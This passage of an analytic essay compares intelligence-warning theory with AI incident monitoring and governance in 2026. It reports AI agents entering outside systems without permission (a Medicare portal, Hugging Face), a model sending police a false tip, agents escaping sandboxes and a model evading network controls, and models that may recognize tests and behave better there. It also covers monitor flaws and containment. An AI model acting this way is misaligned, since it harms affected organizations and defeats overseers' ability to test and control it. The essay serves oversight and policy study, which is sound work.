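Federal News Network reads the strategy's title as a tacit admission that the agencies had preferred secret sources. But the strategy leaves open-source work spread across all 18 intelligence organizations. The CIA director oversees the work, with help from an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which the government has since shrunk. The Pentagon has its own strategy and council, which the Defense Intelligence Agency describes in its *Defense OSINT Strategy 2024–2028*.

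Congress has moved slowly. Intelligence Online's *Washington's OSINT reform under threat from agencies* (2025) reports that several agencies worked to change a plan by lawmakers to simplify how agencies buy commercial data. The reform later went on hold. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would make agencies state how much money and how many people they devote to open sources. It would also encourage shared services, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The bill would not create the agency Zegart proposes, but separate budget figures would at least let Congress test her claim of neglect. In August the committee recommended professionalizing open-source work.

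Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate's committee, has different priorities. JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* quotes him saying that his committee's bill would return the agencies to their "core mission" of clandestine collection. The agencies' resistance and Cotton's preference for secrets fit both Zegart's account of why the reform is difficult and Betts's rule that the changes most likely to help are hard to make.

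### More pictures and more noise

The orthodox school would expect more data to bring more noise. Suppose software examines pictures of 5,000 military sites, five of which are preparing for an attack. It flags 95% of the sites that are preparing and 1% of those that are not. The table shows what happens if the agency then adds 45,000 less important sites, none of which is preparing.

| Search | Real preparations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
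|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 sites, one check | About 5 | About 50 | 9% |
| 50,000 sites, one check | About 5 | About 500 | 1% |
| 50,000 sites, two independent checks | 4 or 5 | About 5 | 47% |

The extra pictures make the alarms almost worthless until a second, independent check removes most of the errors. Such checks are the reformists' best answer to the problem of noise. Allison Puccioni, who led a Stanford team that documented Russian atrocities in Ukraine, told Zegart that pictures and videos become much more informative when researchers check them against satellite images. But two sensors can confirm only that troops are in a field. If the troops are there for an exercise, the alarm will be false even though both sensors are right.

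Agencies can also fail to use information they already have. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. Analysts at the CIA and the Counterterrorism Center had access to information about him but did not search all their databases, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). More data would not have prevented that failure, though better search software might have.

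Zegart largely agrees with Betts about intentions. She writes that open sources are no substitute for a spy in a foreign leader's inner circle. She argues that if private researchers count the silos, spies will have more time to find out what the silos are for. This is sensible, but it means that open-source intelligence would free secret collectors for other work rather than replace them.

Whether leaders will heed open-source warnings is also doubtful. Officials can show an open-source finding to allies, journalists and voters without exposing a spy, so a leader who ignores it may have to explain why. Yet Zelensky could see the satellite pictures and still played down the danger. On September 12, 2023, Hamas published a video of its fighters practicing an assault through a replica of the border fence. Israeli officers who believed Hamas was deterred had little reason to take a public video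 more seriously than Hamas's secret attack plan, which they already had.

Publicity can make a crisis harder to settle. In 1962 Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets took theirs out of Cuba. Zegart thinks he might not have dared to make the deal if the public could have seen satellite pictures.

### Amateurs and fakes

Amateurs do not have to train or answer to anyone, and their mistakes can spread quickly. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users wrongly named two people as suspects, and news organizations repeated the claim. Zegart wants the agency she proposes to develop standards of method and ethics with responsible private groups. Standards would help those groups, but the people most likely to accuse a stranger online would probably ignore them.

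Deception also takes little effort. In December 2016 Pakistan's defense minister responded to a made-up news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. Later, somebody used AI-generated video to impersonate Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, in calls to Ukrainian officials. The American strategy also warns that generative AI makes factual errors when analysts use it to summarize text.

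Reformists reply that analysts can check where material came from and compare it with evidence the forger does not control. A forger can fake a video more easily than alter the archives of several satellite companies. But checking takes time, and an agency that must debunk rumors has less time for real threats. In a fast crisis, a leader may respond before anyone has finished checking.

### When companies stop selling pictures

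The 2026 war with Iran exposed a more basic weakness: open-source analysts depend on satellite images that companies can withhold at a government's request. In March the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the region by 14 days, and in April it withheld them indefinitely after the US government asked all satellite companies to do so, according to Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that Planet still planned to release some images case by case. It restored at least some access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from November that restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf,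 Gaza and Lebanon and hindered monitoring of Iran's nuclear program.

The government had a real security reason for the restrictions. Iran had used commercial pictures to watch American forces in Iraq before a missile attack in 2020 that wounded more than 100 people. According to safehousebriefing, American intelligence concluded in 2026 that Iran had used material from the Chinese company MizarVision to help identify targets. But earlier pictures had also revealed more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted, and the restrictions did not stop Chinese companies from publishing their own pictures.

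Private observers can therefore lose access to their evidence just when a war makes it most useful. Washington also cut off Ukraine's access to some American commercial satellite images for several days in March 2025. A reformist could answer that agencies and researchers should buy from companies in several countries, or rely on public satellites such as the European Union's Copernicus system. In July 2026, however, the EU agreed to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf by 24 hours at Washington's request, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). Such a delay would hardly matter to someone counting silos in a desert, but it might have held back the radar image of the column near Belgorod until after the invasion had begun.

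## Institutions that monitor AI, and the defects a reformist would fix

When one satellite company withholds its pictures, researchers can sometimes buy pictures from another. Evidence about the most advanced AI models is harder to replace, because the few companies that build them hold most of it. In 2026 several of these companies found that their AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had entered other organizations' systems without permission during training or testing. Some of those organizations learned of it only weeks or months later.

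The bodies that monitor AI try to prevent two kinds of surprise: technological surprise about what a model can do, and incidents in which an agent takes a harmful action its developer did not intend. Writers on the 2026 incidents discuss law and safety rather than Betts and Zegart, so any comparison between AI companies and the CIA or the FBI is an inference that goes beyond their work.

### Who was watching in December 2026

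The main American body for testing AI is a small division of the Commerce Department, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn. In September President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the division is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. It puts the division's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, gives $15 million, against nearly $90 million in Britain.

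Developers decide whether the American government sees their models before release. Under an order of June 2, they may offer access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, but the order rules out compulsory licensing (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finished the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later it had not published the framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were adequate.

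In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Members discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its report to the president is due in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches.

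The UK AI Security Institute has much more money than CAISSI, but it too tests models by agreement with developers. The British government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI, the most advanced models.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents, fine companies for misleading answers, and test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. It sent its first formal demands on August 29. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported.

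Private groups fill some of the gaps. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Epoch AI tracks benchmark scores, computing power and other trends, mostly from public sources. Neither can compel a company to show it anything. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

### Collection: records that nobody had read

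In June an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When it had trouble finding the data, it entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the access happened on June 18 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)).

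OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, only because another incident had made it review its earlier training and tests. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test in July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and four days later OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible.

In a third case, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, and the company took about two months to notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the dates.

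| Incident | Agent acted | Developer discovered it | Affected organization learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, without the developer |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Australia's government did not hear about the Medicare portal for 84 days, and for about 58 of them OpenAI did not know either. Most of the delay in Philadelphia also came before the company noticed. In the watch-list failure, by contrast, the CIA already knew about al-Mihdhar's visa. OpenAI had records of what its model had done but had not examined them closely enough. A rule about prompt reporting would have shortened only the delay after the company noticed.

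The defect was nevertheless at least partly correctable. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. If companies could find these cases within weeks of looking, they could presumably have found them earlier. This is the best evidence for a reformist view of AI monitoring. It also suggests that the known incidents are an incomplete sample, since they include only those that somebody later searched for and recognized.

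The first of two repairs is better records. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, asked developers, in voluntary guidance, to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy institute, proposes that the law specify which data developers must keep. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. With such a method, Hugging Face might have been able to tell OpenAI whose agents were attacking, instead of leaving OpenAI to work it out.

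The second repair is outside access to models that companies are still training or using internally. The Medicare model was internal, so a government test shortly before release would have come too late or never happened. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models, but only before release or major changes. A Commission official said that the EU's AI Act similarly does not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*), by which time a warning would be too late to prevent the escape.

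Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and can watch its models during development, could close this gap. They could see a problem months before a government tester does. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accept embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company controls what they see and how long they stay. A reformist would want the law to guarantee their access and let them report to a regulator without the company's approval.

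### Analysis: dissent and independence

Even complete records would need interpretation. Like the Israeli analyst V. and the FBI agent in Phoenix, employees of an AI company may see a danger before their superiors do, but their careers and often the value of their shares depend on the company.

One warning from inside a company reached Washington in 2026, but only because an Anthropic engineer resigned and spoke publicly. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes afterward. An engineer who resigns can no longer see new test results, so it would be better to protect employees who report dangers without resigning. California already gives some of this protection to employees of frontier developers. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says there are signs that large majorities in the new Congress might support whistleblower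 protections for AI staff, though it says this support is less clear than for some other measures.

Legal protection would help a dissenter speak but would not make managers agree. V. was free to send her e-mail, and senior officers read it. A company could reduce the problem by having someone outside the product team answer each serious objection in writing, so that a later investigator could see why managers rejected it. Betts would probably reply that busy managers would soon treat the written answer as a formality.

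Government analysts face a different pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let officials alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Betts described the same dilemma in intelligence, where analysts who keep their distance from policymakers may be ignored. Publishing CAISSI's results again would partly address the problem, because outsiders could check whether its judgments changed when its reporting line did.

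### Transmission: whom to tell, and how soon

US federal law does not clearly require companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test and enter someone else's system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the state and European rules that do exist.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
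| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. The three states define a critical safety incident in essentially the same narrow way, and Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold.

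The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says in non-binding guidance that it also covers cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

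If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare case, counting from when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, Australia would have heard around August 18 instead of September 10. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have heard about August 30. By either date, the intrusion would already have been two months old. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

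Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox. Two weeks passed before Albanese announced the intrusion, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes e-mails and texts that reveal delays inside the Australian government too. OpenAI deserves most of the blame for the late notice, but a government that wants prompt warnings also has to tell companies where to send them and have someone ready to read them.

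In the United States, several bodies could receive reports of AI incidents, but no single body is responsible for them. The October guidance sets up channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing another reporting system for the Super Intelligence Force. California has its own process, and New York and Illinois will soon have theirs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of House members started a caucus in November that also plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Each of these bodies may assume that another is dealing with an incident, as the committees that oversaw the FBI did before September 11.

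The obvious fix is a single office that receives every report, confirms it and warns whoever is in danger. Betts's objections to consolidation apply to such an office, which could lose a report or keep it from others, as Colonel White allegedly did with the forecasts of Sputnik. Automatically copying each report to two other agencies would reduce this risk without making companies decide whom to call.

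Companies also need a reason to be candid. Hoefer notes that a good report, which states what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI therefore proposes trial "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. On November 12 the Super Intelligence Force discussed a similar idea for banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure that suffer AI-powered attacks (UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*). Too much protection would let a careless company escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it quickly. Protecting the act of reporting, but not the negligence that caused the incident, seems a reasonable compromise, although companies would still have some reason to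 fear reporting.

### Near misses and the flood of reports

The October guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. GovAI wants the law to require companies to report near misses too.

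A record of near misses would reduce the bias of studying failures alone. It would include cases in which safeguards succeeded, which investigators could compare with those in which they failed.

A reporting law would also lower the threshold for an alarm. Suppose ten developers each report 20 near misses a month and an analyst needs two working days to examine one. The recipient would need 20 analysts, and CAISI would struggle to pay them and still test models. Without enough analysts, reports would pile up unread, and a serious one could look like the rest. This would repeat the FBI's mistake of gathering leads that nobody combined. Sorting reports by severity would help if someone occasionally checked the ones marked minor.

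### Action: who can respond

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on September 29, commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that all of this is voluntary. According to Delo, the accord sets no deadline for reporting incidents and does not require companies to notify a regulator. The Super Intelligence Force can reprimand companies and advise the president, but it is not a regulator. In the United States, the decision to stop a dangerous model therefore rests mostly with the company that built it.

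American officials were at least receptive in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website when a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them. Clayton said that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and prevent it from happening again, and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). Dahl's theory predicts this kind of attention after a series of recent incidents, while Betts's predicts that it will fade if a quiet year follows.

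A law would last longer than an official's attention. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. But a president who opposes binding rules can veto them, and 80,000 Hours thinks Congress could hardly override a veto at the present level of concern. Zegart's account of intelligence reform fits this situation well because many people know about the defect but opponents can easily block the repair.

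The details of such a law could also weaken it. The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would in effect approve models it had not examined.

### What better organization would not fix

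METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and one Anthropic model had already reached at least that level. Above it, the test can't distinguish a somewhat better model from a much better one. METR can write harder tasks, so this is partly a matter of money. But it also has to measure how long each task takes a person. For a month-long task that takes a month, and developers may have released a better model by then.

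Evaluators also have no standard way to test agents that act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still make a huge mistake along the way. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by examining every step, although that takes much more work.

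A harder problem is that a model might recognize a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of misbehaving in each test it doesn't recognize, and the tests are independent. It would pass ten such tests in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. If it recognized 80% of tests and behaved well in those, its chance of misbehaving would fall to 10% per test, and it would pass all ten about 35% of the time. A model that recognized every test would always pass. The CIA had the same difficulty with Iraq, because failing to find weapons was weak evidence of their absence if any weapons would have been well hidden. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they can't easily know how many the model has recognized.

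Forecasting has not filled the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts about future progress, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating that progress. The experts erred because they expected slower change, as American analysts did with the Soviet bomb, and not because they lacked secret documents or a place to send warnings. Regular scoring could teach them to adjust, but a correction based on the last few years would fail if progress slowed or suddenly sped up.

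The reporting rules also depend on a developer being able to watch its model. Matias and Zhang warn that anyone can download some capable models and run them privately. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal ran such a worm, no company would have records of the model's activity to report, so governments would have to rely on victims and ordinary police work.

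### How far the military analogy goes

AI monitoring resembles military warning in that the evidence is incomplete, many alarms will be false, and the people who notice a danger can rarely stop it themselves. A finding may have to pass from an engineer to a manager, an official and then a minister, and any of them can delay or dismiss it.

The greatest difference is that the developer holds the evidence and has commercial reasons to withhold it. An intelligence agency exists to warn, though it may hoard secrets. An AI company sells products, and an alarming report can drive away customers and investors or bring lawsuits and regulation. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Fischer and Presta report that when Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when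 *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, perhaps because a company looks more trustworthy if it reports its own mistakes than if a journalist exposes them.

This conflict of interest makes voluntary reporting less reliable than anything Zegart found inside the CIA, but it also makes reform more promising. A regulator could obtain by legal order much of what a spy would have to steal from an enemy. No American law could have made Japan's navy hand over its plans in 1941, but Congress could require an American company to keep its logs, admit inspectors and report incidents within three days.

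However, a legal order can obtain only what the company knows or has recorded. OpenAI did not know in June that its model had entered the Medicare portal, whereas somebody in Tokyo knew the plan before Pearl Harbor. A developer may also be unable to predict what its next model will do, and in this respect AI is more like the Iranian revolution than a planned attack.

The analogy is closest for foreign developers. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Delo's article argues that both governments must first get the information from their own companies. China has more power over its companies than the United States does, yet it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, and many of its best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to the models. If Beijing doesn't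 learn of an incident or chooses not to report it, American officials will have to depend on spies, intercepted messages and public clues, with the limits Betts described.

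## AI governance that works without timely warning

Betts told NATO's planners in 1982 to build defenses that would hold even if leaders hesitated. Applied to AI, his advice is to choose safeguards that limit harm even if the decisive warning comes late, stays ambiguous, or is ignored by the people who receive it. Most AI safety policies since 2023 instead have developers look for a sign of danger and then act.

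### How if-then commitments depend on warning

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises by developers that if a model has capability X, they will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. The capability that triggers the promise is called a tripwire. In the main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise someone with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person is assumed to have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

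Such promises are attractive because people can agree to them without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

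Safeguards triggered by a tripwire capability depend on developers noticing it. Nobody can run the ideal test, because volunteers would have to make real weapons. Developers instead give a model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails these could not manage the harder one. This works only while models fail, because passing an easy task doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly or giving it too few tools. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that testing will probably never rule out a tripwire capability completely. It suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when the capability seems near. This helps if models improve gradually, but a single training run could take a model past the whole buffer.

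The commitment also requires that somebody has chosen the right tripwire, managers accept the test result, the safeguards are ready, and the company is willing to bear the delay. If detection and each of these four steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the commitment would work only 59% of the time.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people ignore tripwires. An if-then commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI showed what looked like deception. Models have since shown this, and development has continued. But nobody made that commitment, so this is better evidence that standards shift than that companies break their promises. A critic responding to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* put the objection more bluntly: "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

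### What a better hit rate is worth

A calculation shows when relying on warning makes sense. Suppose a harmful event that would cost 1,000 has a 2% chance of happening each year. An agency that relies on warning raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless years. Responding to an alarm costs 20 and prevents all the harm. The alternative is a standing precaution that removes 80% of the loss whether or not anyone foresees the danger.

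| Policy | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| No protection | 20 |
| Warning that catches 70% of threats | 7.3 |
| Warning that catches 95% of threats | 2.4 |
| Standing precaution alone | 4 plus its price |
| Precaution and 70% warning | 2.5 plus its price |
| Precaution and 95% warning | 1.6 plus its price |

With a hit rate of 70%, missed threats cost 6 a year on average (2% × 30% × 1,000), responses to real threats cost 0.3 and false alarms cost 1. The precaution is then better if it costs less than about 3.3 a year. With a hit rate of 95%, relying on warning is cheaper even if the precaution is free. If the precaution is free, the total costs of the two options are equal at a hit rate of about 87%. The choice therefore depends on how far reform can raise the hit rate, which the schools dispute.

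A government can also have both the better warning system and the precaution. In this example, the precaution is worth up to 4.8 a year with the weaker warning system and up to 0.8 with the better one. A reformist who succeeded in improving warning would still want cheap precautions, but not expensive ones.

In the example, leaders always act on alarms. If they ignored half of them, an agency that caught 95% of threats would leave an average loss of about 11.2, which is worse than the result for the agency that caught 70% and whose leaders always acted. Betts's claim about leaders would then matter more than his claims about evidence.

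Nobody knows what share of future AI dangers safety tests would catch. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. Engineers can't measure the tests' hit rate, but they can often measure how well a lock or a firewall works by attacking it.

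### Making the case for safety before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof in an if-then commitment, which lets a developer continue unless it finds clear evidence of danger. If the evidence is ambiguous, the developer has to stop because it has no clear evidence of safety.

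On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyze than an airliner or a reactor. The guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to this kind of training, not to when employees or customers later use the model.

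Bu Shuqing describes the review process in a Chinese article for Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI Releases AI Training Safety Guidelines*. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company is also supposed to have a plan ready for stopping every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case.

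The written dissent resembles the devil's advocate that Betts distrusted. Israel's experience suggests another problem. Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, notes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025) that officers in its devil's advocate unit served there temporarily before returning to ordinary posts, so they had their careers to think about. An OpenAI employee who writes a dissent is in much the same position. The vetoes help, but the people who hold them also work for the company.

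A safety case can also be wrong. In an earlier set of sketches, Anthropic wrote that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's list a big improvement in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but he worried that listing risks one by one leaves out the risks nobody thought of. He also wanted an attempted violation to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. A safety case depends less on timely warning than an if-then commitment does, but whoever writes it still has to imagine the danger. If the argument relies on tests that the model recognizes, it may look convincing even when it is false. OpenAI addresses this in its guidelines by asking developers to track how often models recognize tests and to stop if the rate exceeds a set level.

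### Acting before the danger is proven

Precautionary classification means treating a model as dangerous when its developer can't rule the danger out. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). It later took the same approach at the next level, Critical, with Astra, a model that could perhaps find unknown security flaws and attack well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached that level and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI confirmed the classification in early September, so the precaution put the extra monitoring in place a few weeks sooner than waiting for confirmation would have.

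This method will produce more false alarms, but they do less damage than a mistaken mobilization because the developer loses time and money without frightening an enemy. Someone still has to suspect the capability first, however.

Standing containment needs even less warning, because it is in place even if nobody suspects the model. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has moved toward training its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can do, a virtual machine that separates it from the computer underneath, and a network that isolates the whole cluster. A single careless setting can cause a lapse in containment, so OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

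The tests found weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI admitting that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for them to also hide from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. Several layers of safeguards protect better than one only if the same agent can't defeat them all in the same way.

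Containment also has to prevent theft, because pauses and reviews at the company that made a model would not affect a copy held by a rival. 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. It suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models.

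### From an alarm to a shutdown

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rules OpenAI had published a month earlier required staff to pause an activity if they could not clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, they were about two hours late.

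This was a small failure of the kind Betts describes. OpenAI's September guidelines address it by having the system pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. *OpenAI Reveals That a Model Slipped Its Controls*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that the company also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The controls are part of the shared computer system, so they don't depend on each research team installing its own switch.

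The automatic pause is the more important change, because a fast switch saves little time if managers spend two hours deciding whether to use it. Companies would also need to rehearse both, to find out whether the right people answer at 3 a.m. and whether a pause stops copies of the model that run elsewhere. 80,000 Hours sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support legal requirements for "kill switches". Shutdown still depends on an alarm, but it can work even if the alarm comes minutes after the trouble starts, whereas an if-then commitment needs an alarm months earlier.

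### Liability, insurance and resilience

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In the numerical example, a developer liable for the full loss of 1,000 would pay 20 a year on average. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 0.4% would reduce that by 16, so the developer has reason to buy it without any warning that harm is near.

The incentive nearly disappears if the company can't pay. A developer with assets of 100 can lose at most 100, so the same precaution saves it only 1.6 a year. Mowshowitz similarly would accept some damage from AI experiments if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but not if the damage might be unlimited.

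A law could require developers to carry insurance for losses they could not pay for themselves. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. They would have to estimate the yearly risk with almost no past disasters to go by, and they might exclude the largest losses, which matter most. But they would need only a rough idea of how likely harm is in general, not warning of a particular event.

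Courts can also act before harm occurs. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. A judge considering such an order has to decide whether the danger is real, which brings back the problem of ambiguous evidence.

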